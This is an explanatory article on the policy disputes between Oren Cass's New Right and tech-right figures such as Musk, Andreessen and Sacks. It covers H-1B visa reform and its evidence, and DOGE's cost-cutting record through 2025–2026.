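# Oren Cass and the "tech right" in the Republican coalition after the 2024 election

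## Who are Oren Cass and the tech right, and how did they come to share a party?

Oren Cass (born 1983) is an American policy writer and the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. He wants the Republican Party to judge economic policy by whether it gives workers jobs that can support a family, and to stop assuming that free markets will provide those jobs on their own. The tech right is a loose group of technology founders and investors who backed Donald Trump or moved toward the Republicans, including Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale. Trump's victory in November 2024 brought allies of Cass and members of the tech right into the same government. The two groups have since disagreed over skilled immigration, government cuts, artificial intelligence and who should speak for the party.

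### Cass and his working hypothesis

Cass started out as a management consultant at Bain & Company and became domestic policy director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign while still at Harvard Law School. He traces his break with Republican orthodoxy to that job. In *Oren Cass* (2026), a podcast by Bateman and Cass, he recalls writing the standard Republican briefing on free trade for Romney, who said it was fine but asked what they were going to do about China. Cass looked for an answer and became convinced that the party's position was mostly dogma and that trade with China had been a bad deal for many workers.

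He set out an alternative in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018), written while he was a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank. The book's "working hypothesis" is that long-term prosperity depends above all on a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities, and that such a labor market should therefore be the central aim of public policy.

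An invented example shows how this differs from a test of consumer prices. Suppose the government must decide whether to let in cheap Chinese furniture. A million households would each save $60 a year, or $60 million in all. A furniture factory would close, and its 500 workers would find other jobs paying $20,000 a year less, a loss of $10 million. The imports pass a test of consumer prices because households save money. They also pass a fuller economic accounting that subtracts the lost wages, because the households could compensate the workers and still have $50 million left. They may well fail Cass's test, since 500 people would lose work that supported a family in the town where they live.

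An important question in this debate is whether a government check can make up for a lost job. At Harvard in November 2024, Cass showed a chart of Americans' growing reliance on federal benefits. He said someone who cares chiefly about purchasing power could see it as a "massive victory", according to the Harvard Gazette's *How free-market policymakers got it all wrong for decades*. Cass thinks that most Americans find this reliance unsettling and that a country cannot thrive this way for long. Critics focus instead on buyers, and the economist Donald Boudreaux has objected that tariffs push people into purchases they would not freely choose.

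Bateman, who hosts the podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, raised another objection with Cass, that Americans live in bigger houses, get better medical care and go to college in greater numbers than earlier generations did. Cass agrees that material living standards have never been higher but says the usual statistics miss a loss of access. If new houses are twice as large and cost twice as much, economists may record no inflation, yet a family that wanted the small house can no longer buy one. The argument is strong where the cheaper version has vanished from the market, as Cass says starter homes have, and weaker for goods like televisions. The hypothesis also doesn't establish how much more consumers should pay to keep a given number of jobs. Cass calls that tradeoff "prudential", a matter of judgment case by case.

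American Compass, which Cass founded in February 2020, develops policy proposals based on the hypothesis. It has proposed a tariff on all imports that would rise each year until the trade deficit closed, a national development bank, limits on share buybacks, a monthly credit for working families, and bargaining between unions and employers across whole industries. The group is small, with 13 staff in 2024, but it has powerful allies. JD Vance and Marco Rubio both signed its 2020 statement in favor of worker representation and spoke at its gala in June 2025, when they were vice president and secretary of state. About three dozen people with ties to the group took posts in Trump's second administration.

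### The tech right and its reasons

Not long after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the political writer Richard Hanania offered an early definition of the group in *Understanding the Tech Right*. He wrote that its members accept inequality, as the right does, and welcome change, as the left does. They are mostly libertarian on economics but support tough policing and public spending on science. They like legal immigration, and Hanania himself described restrictions on immigration and trade as "a kind of right-wing form of affirmative action" for Americans. He concluded that "conservative" was the wrong word for them, though Cass told Bateman it was exactly the right word for himself.

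Most of these people came to Trump late. In 2016 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, stood out among technology leaders for endorsing Trump, while Andreessen called Hillary Clinton the "obvious choice", as Mead recounts in *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians*. But Sacks and Andreessen had backed the party before, supporting Romney in 2012, according to The New York Review of Books. Cass was also on Romney's side in that campaign, which he says turned him against the party's economics.

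Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explain their shift by saying that an unwritten deal with progressive politicians broke down around 2016. Under that deal, as The Scholar's Stage's *Uber Is a Poor Replacement for Utopia* summarizes it, liberals treated consumer technology as a force for progress, and a founder who gave generously to charity could keep both a fortune and a good name. Later, more specific complaints concerned speech and regulation, including the Biden administration's expansion of antitrust enforcement. Hanania saw Twitter before the sale as a place that amplified the left and suppressed conservatives. The 2024 Republican platform promised crypto investors an end to what it called an "unlawful and unAmerican Crypto crackdown", words that The New York Review of Books quoted as a sufficient explanation of the industry's support. The platform also pledged to repeal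 Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

Several of these complaints share a concern with national strength. Mead, a foreign policy scholar at the Hudson Institute, writes that the technology leaders around Trump see the United States and China in a race to develop and apply AI. They regard the European Union, with its 2024 rules on AI, as a warning of what regulation does to an industry. On this view, light domestic regulation helps the United States compete abroad.

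The four figures who matter most to Cass's disputes stress different parts of this case:

- **Elon Musk**, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has argued for freer speech online, more legal immigration and a much smaller federal bureaucracy. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting effort, from the inauguration on January 20, 2025 until the end of May 2025.
- **Marc Andreessen**, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the 2020 manifesto "It's Time to Build" and campaigns for "Little Tech", his name for start-ups, as a source of American power. He has been frank that a firm which invests in start-ups has a self-interest in this, in a remark quoted in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*.
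- **David Sacks**, a venture capitalist and former chief operating officer of PayPal, holds that too much regulation could cost the United States a lead over China of six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.
- **Joe Lonsdale**, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, supported Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, before he backed Trump. He founded the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas that promotes market-based reforms of state government.

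Trump named Sacks White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency on December 5, 2024, after Sacks had raised money from technology donors, including at an event in his San Francisco home, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). The post was part-time and legally limited to 130 days of service, which did not have to be consecutive and lasted until March 2026. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers alongside Michael Kratsios, Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him calling public fear of the technology "a panic". That same month, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar, which Gold (2026) interpreted as an attempt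 to repair the industry's image in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*.

The sincerity of the move to the right is still debatable. Mead notes that many observers consider it a transaction, and by February 2025 Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in government contracts, subsidies, loans and tax credits. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, thinks the transactional account fits some people better than others. Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have left the Democrats over Biden-era policy, and by early 2026 one writer who follows the industry saw embarrassment and retreat among people like them. Thiel's hostility to established institutions is older and deeper, and populism is what attracts technologists like him. Skilled immigration is a better test of sincerity than deregulation, which technologists could support out of either conviction or self-interest.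 On immigration, the industry's need for workers conflicts with the wishes of Trump's voters.

The tech right is also much smaller than the technology industry. In 2024 The New York Review of Books judged that Trump's supporters were still a minority among the industry's wealthy leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Tim Cook attended the 2025 inauguration, but their attendance alone is weak evidence of what they believe.

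Vance did more than anyone to connect this group with Cass's. He had worked as an investor before entering the Senate and was close to both Sacks and American Compass. In March 2025 he told a conference sponsored by Andreessen Horowitz that he was "a proud member" of both the populist and the technology camps, and that the two need not conflict.

### New Right, tech right and Reaganite right

Cass calls his own side the New Right, meaning conservatives who want government to shape markets to serve workers, families and domestic industry. Other writers use the term more loosely, and McGillis applies it to technologists like Thiel. Both Cass's New Right and the tech right differ from the Reaganite right, the older Republican school that favors low taxes, free trade and light regulation.

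| | New Right | Tech right | Reaganite right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main economic aim** | Work that supports families and communities | Rapid technological progress and national power | Growth through free markets |
| **Trade** | Tariffs to rebuild industry | Divided, with some tolerance for protection | Free trade |
| **Immigration** | Less low-wage labor | More skilled workers, flexible on the rest | Open to employers' demand for labor |
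| **Regulation** | Rules that steer markets toward workers | As little as possible for new technology | Light across the economy |
| **Unions** | Stronger, in new forms | Little at stake for most firms | Generally opposed |

Mead's essay helps explain why the first two groups could share a party. Companies such as Meta trade few physical goods, so tariffs hurt them less than they hurt Walmart. Their workforces are small and well paid, which makes unions less of a threat. If automation is about to displace manual workers, technology leaders also have little reason to fight for low-skilled immigration. Mead is describing a group, and not every member fits the description. Musk, for example, said in April 2025 that he hoped for zero tariffs between the United States and Europe.

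Mead and Cass both invoke Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary. Mead calls these leaders "Tech Hamiltonians" after Hamilton, who wanted government and private enterprise to build national power together. Cass cites him as the founder of an American tradition of protected markets and federal investment.

"Reaganite" is a more awkward label, partly because Cass calls "market fundamentalism" a post-Reagan development. He points out that Reagan raised taxes at least five times and protected American industry against Japan. In his account, Reagan's coalition joined social conservatives, economic libertarians and foreign policy hawks who all hated communism, and the libertarians took over the party's economic policy once the Cold War ended.

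In November 2026 Cass wrote in *The New York Times* that the New Right and the Reaganites would fight over the party after Trump. Ramesh Ponnuru (2026) replied in *False Choices for the Right* that he had some sympathy for each side but doubted that either existed as Cass described it. Ponnuru has a stake in the dispute because he edits *National Review*, a magazine long associated with the Reaganites. The passages he quotes from Cass's essay also show why the tech right is hard to place on either side. Cass charges the Reaganites with promoting cryptocurrencies and resisting limits on addictive social media, but cryptocurrency is also a cause that drew technology investors to Trump.

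Nationalists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also oppose the tech right, for reasons that only partly overlap with Cass's. Both men put American workers ahead of employers' demand for foreign labor, but Bannon's deeper objection is about loyalty. In an interview quoted in The American Conservative's *MAGA Must Resolve Tech vs. Populist Tensions*, he calls the Silicon Valley leaders "technofeudalists" who think of America as an idea, while he sees it as a country with a border and citizens. He also wants to break the power of the wealthy elite, including technology billionaires, and told a Harvard audience, "I am not a conservative." Cass is less hostile. In *Can the Tech Bros Find a Home in the Conservative Coalition*, he praised Andreessen's manifesto as a model of how technologists could contribute, but warned them that success in business does not make them skilled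 at politics.

The main points of dispute, in order, are:

- **August 2024:** Cass's essay on the place of "tech bros" in the conservative coalition
- **December 2024:** H-1B visas, the temporary US work permits for skilled jobs
- **January to May 2025:** Musk's leadership of DOGE
- **2025 and 2026:** sales of advanced AI chips to China
- **December 2025:** Trump's executive order against state AI laws
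- **November 2026:** Cass's essay on the Republican Party after Trump

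## What did the H-1B dispute of December 2024 turn on?

Trump's coalition had its first public quarrel before he took office. In the last week of December 2024, technology investors and opponents of immigration argued on X about H-1B visas for skilled workers. Cass joined in after the holidays. He thought the two camps mostly agreed on how to fix the program, and that the real offense was how technology leaders had talked about American workers.

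### How the visa works

Congress created the H-1B in 1990 for "specialty occupations", jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. The employer applies on the worker's behalf. The government issues up to 85,000 of these visas a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Competing Visions of H-1B Reform* (2026). Universities and government research organizations are exempt from the cap. A visa lasts three years and is renewable for three more, or longer if the worker has applied for a green card (permanent residence). Kishi's *Fix the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), a policy brief for American Compass, gives an estimate of about 680,000 people in H-1B jobs in fiscal year 2024.

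Employers submit more than three times as many registrations as there are visas under the cap, according to Neufeld (2025), who directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Until 2026 the government chose among registrations at random, so a company with one hard-to-fill job had the same chance per registration as an outsourcing firm with hundreds of interchangeable jobs. Thirteen of the 30 largest users of capped visas in fiscal year 2022 were outsourcing firms.

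Employers generally don't have to advertise the job to Americans first, but they must pay the "prevailing wage". The Labor Department sets this wage at four levels, roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay in the occupation, so the lowest two are below the local median.

The visa also makes it harder for workers to leave their employer, which gives them less power to ask for a raise. They can change jobs only if the new employer files a fresh petition. The columnist Ann Coulter overstated this restriction during the dispute when she wrote that Americans can leave a company and H-1B workers can't (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The Harvard economist George Borjas, whose figures Kishi cites, found that 9.4 percent of H-1B workers change jobs in a year, against 20 to 25 percent of comparable Americans.

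### From Krishnan's post to Trump's statement

The dispute arose from a post by the venture capitalist Sriram Krishnan. Musk had asked for examples of "wasteful" and "insanely dumb" spending that DOGE could cut, and Krishnan replied that anything to "unlock skilled immigration would be huge". He also called for removing the limits on green cards for each country of origin, so his post wasn't specifically about the H-1B.

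Trump later chose Krishnan as an adviser on AI. Price reported in *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* (2024) that Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had traveled with Trump during the campaign, called Krishnan's position "not America First policy" and accused the technology executives around Trump of enriching themselves. Sacks defended Krishnan, pointing out that Krishnan wanted to lift the limits on green cards for individual countries and had not asked for unlimited green cards.

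Musk, who once held an H-1B, wrote that "a permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent" was the main limit on Silicon Valley. Lonsdale argued that the country had to recruit the best people and build the best companies to have the highest standard of living, generous government services and the strongest military. Musk replied that much bad economics comes from the "fixed pie" fallacy, the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. He saw "essentially infinite potential for job and company creation".

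Vivek Ramaswamy, the entrepreneur whom Trump had picked to lead DOGE with Musk, made the most provocative contribution in a December 26 post quoted by RedState (2024). He rejected the idea that Americans are less intelligent and blamed culture for technology companies' preference for foreign-born and first-generation engineers. He wrote that American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence". In *MAGA Is Already Eating Its Own. Pass the Popcorn*, the economist Paul Krugman saw "open contempt" for American workers in posts like this one and noted that Musk had endorsed a claim that American workers were "retarded".

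Trump sided with the technologists on December 28. He told the *New York Post* "I've always liked the visas" and said he had many H-1B workers on his properties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump backs Musk and Ramaswamy on H-1B visas* (2024). In 2016 he had called the program "very bad" for American workers. He may have misremembered which visas his staff held. Price reported that his social media company had used the H-1B, but that the foreign workers at his Mar-a-Lago club included waiters and cooks, whose jobs don't require a degree, as H-1B jobs generally do.

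### Cass's objection

Cass's response, *The H-1B Fight Is About So Much More*, published by American Compass, begins by playing down the policy dispute. Cass writes that one side was defending visas for the equivalent of NBA All-Stars, the other was attacking "a modified form of indentured servitude" at outsourcing firms, and almost nobody disagreed with either position. Even Ramaswamy wanted to replace the lottery with selection on merit and stop tying workers to a single employer. Cass considers this close to American Compass's proposal to give the visas to the jobs with the highest wages.

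Cass argues that politics is about more than the details of policy. He thinks this fight was about the "tech libertarians" showing a lack of interest in American workers, or outright disdain for them. His first piece of evidence is a post in which Krishnan, asked how to make government more efficient, proposed more skilled immigration. Cass calls that "a peculiar place to start".

Cass then reduces the benefits Lonsdale lists for Americans to "consumption, redistribution, and empire". This is the same complaint he makes about cheap imports. Finally, he asks why, if the potential for creating jobs is as infinite as Musk suggests, these entrepreneurs can't create "the kinds of jobs that, you know, they could hire Americans for".

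The charge of disdain is well supported in Ramaswamy's case and in the post that Musk endorsed. It is weaker against Lonsdale, who said nothing against American workers. Cass's summary of Lonsdale is also uncharitable, because Lonsdale may have been thinking of wages, which most families' standard of living depends on.

Cass also overstates how much the two sides agreed on policy. Both wanted a better way to choose workers, but they disagreed about how many to admit. Ramaswamy hoped to make entry "simpler & faster" for the best candidates. American Compass wanted to phase down the H-1B while moving to a skills-based immigration system, and its *Table Stakes Immigration* (2024) had called on Congress to cap temporary-worker visas and reduce them over a decade.

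### The number of jobs and the kind of jobs

The tech right's best argument is that an exceptional engineer creates work for other people. Musk has said that he and many of the people who built SpaceX and Tesla are in America because of the H-1B. A company that can't hire such an engineer may grow more slowly or open an office abroad instead of hiring the next-best American, and then it also hires fewer American technicians, salespeople and factory workers. Tesla and SpaceX both run large factories in the United States, so some of the jobs at stake are the sort Cass wants.

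Cass doesn't think that each visa takes one job from an American, so Musk's "fixed pie" objection doesn't apply to him. In *The Once and Future Worker* he wrote that the economy has "no fixed number of jobs" and that immigrants add to the demand for labor as well as the supply. He asks what kind of jobs companies create and who can do them. Musk could be right about the number of jobs and still not have answered Cass, because the economy could add a million software jobs in California and do very little for a machinist in Ohio.

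But Cass doesn't answer Musk on scarcity either. If only a few people in the world can do a job, telling the company to hire an American doesn't help much. Kishi supplies a reply for Cass's side, arguing that a shortage of workers puts useful pressure on employers to train Americans and raise productivity. That is plausible for routine IT support, which a company could teach in months, but much less plausible for the work of a leading AI researcher. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which of these workers the visa brings in, and a random lottery brings in both.

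### Choosing by pay

An example with invented salaries shows what selection by pay would change. Ten people apply for three visas, with job offers of $240,000, $190,000, $160,000, $135,000, $120,000, $105,000, $90,000, $80,000, $70,000 and $60,000. The four lowest offers come from an outsourcing firm.

| | Random lottery | Highest pay first |
|---|---|---|
| **Average salary of the winners** | $125,000 on average over many draws | About $197,000 |
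| **Chance for the $240,000 applicant** | 30 percent | Certain |
| **Chance for the $60,000 applicant** | 30 percent | None |
| **Chance that the outsourcing firm gets at least one visa** | 83 percent | None |
| **If the firm adds ten more applicants at $70,000** | Everyone's chance falls to 15 percent | Nothing changes |

Outsourcing firms did well under the lottery because they could improve their odds by filing more applications, which lowered everyone else's odds (last row). If applicants were selected by pay, these firms would have to offer higher salaries instead.

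This is the reform that Ramaswamy and American Compass could both accept. It would mainly hurt employers who offer useful work at modest pay, and young workers whose salaries have yet to rise. The ranking also leaves the number of visas at three, while Krishnan would presumably want more and American Compass eventually fewer.

### Evidence on wages, jobs and innovation

Researchers have studied both whether employers underpay H-1B workers and whether hiring them hurts Americans. In a February 2026 working paper, Borjas found that H-1B workers earn 16 percent less than similar Americans, which he estimated saves an employer nearly $100,000 over a six-year visa. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration, replied that his two samples came from different years and that he had not adjusted for inflation. With their correction,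 the gap is roughly 5 percent, about a third of his figure. Kishi reports both results and points out that a gap remains. But if the savings shrink in proportion, they come to about $33,000, which would be a poor justification for a $100,000 fee.

Studies disagree about the wider effects of H-1B visas. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won and lost the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Because chance decided the winners, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. An extra visa raised a company's total employment modestly at most, which suggests that the H-1B worker largely replaced someone else the company would have hired. The study found no significant increase in patents.

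Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities*, studied 219 cities between 1990 and 2010. They used settlement patterns from 1980 to separate the effect of foreign scientists and engineers from that of a booming local economy, because these workers tend to move where earlier immigrants in their field settled. When foreign workers in these fields rose by one percentage point of a city's employment, wage growth was about 7 to 8 percentage points higher for college-educated natives and 3 to 4 points higher for natives without a degree.

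Both results can be true. A visa may displace another hire inside one company while the new worker's ideas and spending help other companies in the same city. The lottery study has the cleaner design but can't detect those wider benefits. The city study can, but it assumes that 1980 settlement patterns affect later wages only through immigration.

Business groups often cite a figure that every 100 additional H-1B workers support 183 additional American jobs. Shen (2026) used it on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265*. The figure may overstate the effect of H-1B hiring, because companies sponsor more foreign workers where and when they are already expanding.

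Ozimek has also written a broader reply to critics of the H-1B. He quotes the passage about jobs from Cass's 2018 book and agrees with it, but uses it to argue against Cass's side. He argues that if immigration adds to both supply and demand, it can't make the whole labor market tighter or looser, and can only change which workers face more competition. He and his colleagues matched H-1B workers to their occupations and found that 74 percent were in the best-paid tenth of occupations and 93 percent in the best-paid fifth. Fewer than one in a thousand were in an occupation that pays less than the national median. By this reasoning, cutting H-1B visas protects software engineers and leaves working-class Americans facing relatively more competition.

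Ozimek also objects to the claim that H-1B workers earn "below-median" wages. A software developer in San Jose who earns $200,000 is paid less than the local median for that job, $208,270, but four times the median American wage. American Compass compares pay with the local median for the occupation, while Ozimek compares it with the national median for all workers. Pay below the local median for the occupation may be evidence of undercutting, or may only mean that the worker is young, but it is not evidence that the visa brings in low-wage labor.

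Ozimek's argument is a serious problem for anyone who opposes the H-1B on behalf of the working class, though it doesn't answer the complaint about tied workers. He accepts that expelling every H-1B worker might raise the pay of those left in the same occupations for a while, but he thinks they would lose in the long run because there would be fewer new companies and inventions. He cites a study that attributes 32 percent of American innovation since 1990 to immigrants, but that figure covers immigrants in general and doesn't measure the H-1B's separate contribution.

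### The rules since September 2025

Less than nine months after praising the visas, Trump restricted them. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) imposed a one-year ban on new H-1B workers entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. The fee applied mainly to workers outside the United States. Employers did not have to pay it to extend a visa or to move someone already in the country from another visa to an H-1B.

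In a brief published six months later, Kishi supports the fee in principle but argues that it misses its target. Neufeld had estimated that about 80 percent of registrations were for people already in the country. Outsourcing firms with offices abroad could also bring in staff on the L visa for transfers within a company, then switch them to an H-1B. Kishi wants to extend the fee to these cases. He also wants Congress to make employers advertise each job publicly and to forbid them from filing H-1B petitions within 180 days of laying off similar American workers. A company that uses an outsourcing firm would share liability for such layoffs. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin have introduced bills with similar provisions since 2007, and none has passed.

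Courts disagreed about whether Trump could impose the fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states, holding that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorized, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. On September 18, 2026, Trump extended the restriction for another year, although the court order still blocked it, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). The same day he ordered agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off Americans, Law360 reported.

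In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, to help pay for the immigration system. The charge would cover workers already in the country, which would close most of the gap that Kishi criticized. Shen objected that the department had ignored how employers would respond, even though it acknowledged that the first fee had cut petitions for workers abroad by more than 90 percent. The proposal had not been adopted by the end of September. A smaller change that took effect that month extended a $4,000 fee to visa renewals at companies that depend heavily on foreign workers, as ANI reported in *US H-1B Rule Raises Extension Fees for Firms* (2026).

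In February 2026, a weighted lottery replaced the random one, but it still does not simply select the highest-paid workers. A job at the top wage level gets four entries, and jobs at the lower levels get three, two and one. The levels compare pay within an occupation, so, as Neufeld has shown, an AI researcher starting on $280,000 could get one entry while an experienced acupuncturist on $40,000 gets four. Kishi therefore wants the government to rank offers by dollar value, adjusted for local pay, and then to reconsider whether the $100,000 fee is still needed.

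Neufeld also calculated that large outsourcing firms would win about 8 percent more visas under the weighted lottery. The administration's figures for the first year suggest this was wrong, or at least that the firms changed their behavior. Legal 500 reported that the firms' registrations fell from 24,946 to 2,055. The fee and the new lottery came within months of each other, so these figures can't show which of them caused the drop.

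The job market for recent American graduates has changed little so far. Between September 2025 and June 2026, their unemployment rate fell from 5.8 to 5.7 percent, while the share working in jobs that don't need a degree rose from 41.8 to 42.0 percent. Nine months is too short to judge the policy, and a program that admits 85,000 people a year under its cap could hardly move national averages that quickly.

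## Who should set the Republican agenda, and what happened when Musk tried?

In an August 2024 essay for American Compass, four months before the visa dispute, Cass considered how technology investors might affect the Republican Party as they joined it. He started from the premise that any political movement, even a populist one, needs the support of some elites and donors. For a generation, Republicans relied on Wall Street. Hedge-fund managers gave the party both money and an outlook, and Cass thinks their self-interest pushed it toward a "market fundamentalism that was neither conservative, nor popular, nor wise". He was glad to see their influence fade but worried that the party would replace them with Silicon Valley libertarians and be no stronger for it.

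Musk was Cass's main example of the danger. Trump had recently joined Musk for a live conversation on X, in which they joked about firing striking workers. Cass recommended an article by the populist writer Sohrab Ahmari, who thought the exchange vindicated people who had called Trump's pro-worker talk a façade. Cass also criticized Musk's record on labor and Tesla's ties to China, and called him "a loose cannon and a political liability". He thought politicians who promoted cryptocurrency were wasting time they could have spent on things voters care about.

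Cass still wanted technologists in the coalition, and thought their economic outlook and cultural commitments obviously put them on the right. He liked the broad, hopeful appeal of Andreessen's "It's Time to Build." He directed his warning at founders who mistake business skill for political skill.

If every movement needs donors, and donors' interests shape what it stands for, then a workers' party needs rich backers whose interests match those of workers. Cass's essay doesn't say who they would be.

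### Easy problems and hard problems

Musk took charge of DOGE five months later. In "Why DOGE Will Fail", published by the website UnHerd on February 24, 2025, Cass (2025) compared the project to a chainsaw, which is useful for cutting up a tree but terrible for surgery. He thought Musk had failed to distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

Cass calls a problem easy if it results directly from a policy, so that a president willing to put up with the controversy can solve it by changing the policy. Cass's examples include foreign aid that goes to progressive organizations, diversity training for federal employees and the Biden administration's approach to the border. He credits much of Trump's appeal to boldness with such problems, and he accepts that some of DOGE's work addressed them.

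The federal government makes more than $100 billion a year in "improper payments," meaning payments that it shouldn't have made or that were for the wrong amount. Everyone would like to end them, but some mistakes are inevitable because the government spends over $6 trillion a year, often through programs that rely on applicants' own reports or on state agencies and private companies. Stricter checks also turn away people who qualify.

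Suppose a program pays $1,000 each to a million people, 50,000 of whom don't qualify. A longer application form stops half of the wrong payments, saving $25 million, but 2 percent of the people who do qualify fail to complete it, so 19,000 people each lose $1,000 they were entitled to. An executive order can't remove this tradeoff. Whether the form is worth using depends on how much weight those people's losses deserve.

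The deficit is hard to reduce for a different reason. The government has promised generous health and retirement benefits without collecting enough tax to pay for them, and voters dislike both benefit cuts and tax increases.

Cass argued that DOGE was treating hard problems as easy ones. Its staff had canceled a legal research tool at the Securities and Exchange Commission, apparently because the tool's label resembled a newswire's. They were also firing recent hires, the easiest employees to dismiss, reportedly including specialists in AI and semiconductor manufacturing. Some of DOGE's supporters welcomed the disruption as a way to control the bureaucracy and unsettle opponents. Cass saw no evidence of those benefits and thought the frequent reversals were eroding support for the administration. He predicted that Trump would rein DOGE in, and that Musk's poor political judgment "likely puts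 an expiration date on his time in the president's favor".

### Checking Cass's examples

Cass's most striking example was a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that DOGE listed at $8 billion, almost half of the roughly $16 billion in savings on its first public list. A recent version of the contract was worth $8 million, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025). ICE had already used $3.5 million of it, as MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn't add up* (2025) reported, so canceling it could save at most $4.5 million, less than a thousandth of the original claim. Just over half of the contracts on the list were still open.

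The $8 billion figure had been in the federal contracts database since 2022, so DOGE did not invent it. The contractor told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that it looked like a clerical error. But the figure roughly equaled ICE's annual budget, so anyone who knew the agency should have questioned it. The episode supports Cass's complaint that DOGE was cutting spending without knowing what the money was for.

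The evidence on improper payments is less clear. Agencies estimated $186 billion of them in fiscal year 2025, $24 billion more than the year before, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The increase came largely from programs that had reported no estimate the previous year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year* (2026). The increase therefore doesn't show that DOGE made the problem worse, but the figures don't show a major improvement either.

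The auditors' work also complicates Cass's division of problems into easy and hard. In 2022 they gave Congress ten recommendations for making federal spending more transparent and accountable, and nine were still open in April 2026. At least some useful steps are known, but a president can't take them without Congress.

### What DOGE saved and what it cut

Musk originally aimed to balance the budget by cutting $2 trillion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported DOGE's aims, compared DOGE's results with federal spending and employment data through November 2025. In December 2025, Musk gave a lower figure for the savings (Fortune, 2026) than DOGE had claimed (Washington Times, 2025).

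| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **First target** | $2 trillion | Cato Institute |
| **Later targets** | $1 trillion, then $150 billion | Cato Institute |
| **Savings claimed by DOGE** | $214 billion | The Washington Times |
| **Savings claimed by Musk in December 2025** | $200 billion | Fortune |
| **Change in federal spending, January to November 2025** | Up about $248 billion on a year earlier, after inflation | Cato Institute |
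| **Change in federal employment, January to November 2025** | Down 271,000, or 9 percent | Cato Institute |

Total spending might have risen even faster without DOGE, so a better test of its savings is to compare spending with what forecasters expected. Cato found that spending roughly matched a projection the Congressional Budget Office had made in June 2024, before Trump's election, and that nobody could tell from the spending data when DOGE began. Some savings from canceled contracts would only show up in later years, but they wouldn't be enough to balance the budget.

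DOGE's own figures are also unreliable. NPR found DOGE's savings tracker full of errors and unverifiable claims when the tracker launched, and reported the same problems in October 2025 in *Federal agencies are rehiring workers and spending more after DOGE's push*, published by OPB. DOGE employee Nate Cavanaugh testified in January 2026 that the project had failed to lower the deficit, according to Fortune.

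DOGE's defenders have a better case on the size of the workforce. Cato found no comparable fall in federal employment since the military demobilizations after World War II and the Korean War, and thought Musk should be prouder of the reduction. Musk had called DOGE only "a little bit successful" and said he wouldn't do it again. The White House told NPR that Trump had a mandate to reduce waste, fraud and abuse and was delivering on it.

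Cutting the federal workforce was never likely to save much money, since most federal spending goes to benefits and other transfers. Cato estimates that a 10 percent cut would save about $40 billion a year, and less if agencies hire contractors to do the work. Almost 60 percent of the decline in the workforce came in October 2025, mainly through a buyout offer. A buyout avoids some of the chaos of mass firings, but the government has limited control over who accepts. Cass's test was whether the government kept the people it needed.

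The cuts also cost money. Courts ruled that several agencies had fired employees improperly and had to take them back, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Chainsaw Massacre Ended With Higher Spending*. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, estimated that firings, rehirings, paid leave and lost productivity cost more than $135 billion. Lost productivity is hard to price, so this figure is very uncertain too.

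Another defense is that no White House office could have met Musk's target, because only Congress can change the largest programs. That is true, but it is also what Cass was warning about. Free-market analysts agreed with him. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) quoted Romina Boccia, a budget expert at Cato, as saying that Musk "had good intentions" but misunderstood the limits of executive power. The article suggested that DOGE could have prepared a package of cuts for Congress to consider.

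### Musk's break with Trump

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, three months after Cass's forecast, and publicly fell out with Trump within days. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Cass had correctly predicted that Musk would lose Trump's favor, but he had expected DOGE to be the cause. The quarrel began when Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill for adding to the deficit. Cass also disliked the bill and had called it "a death march through a series of choices that nobody wants to make".

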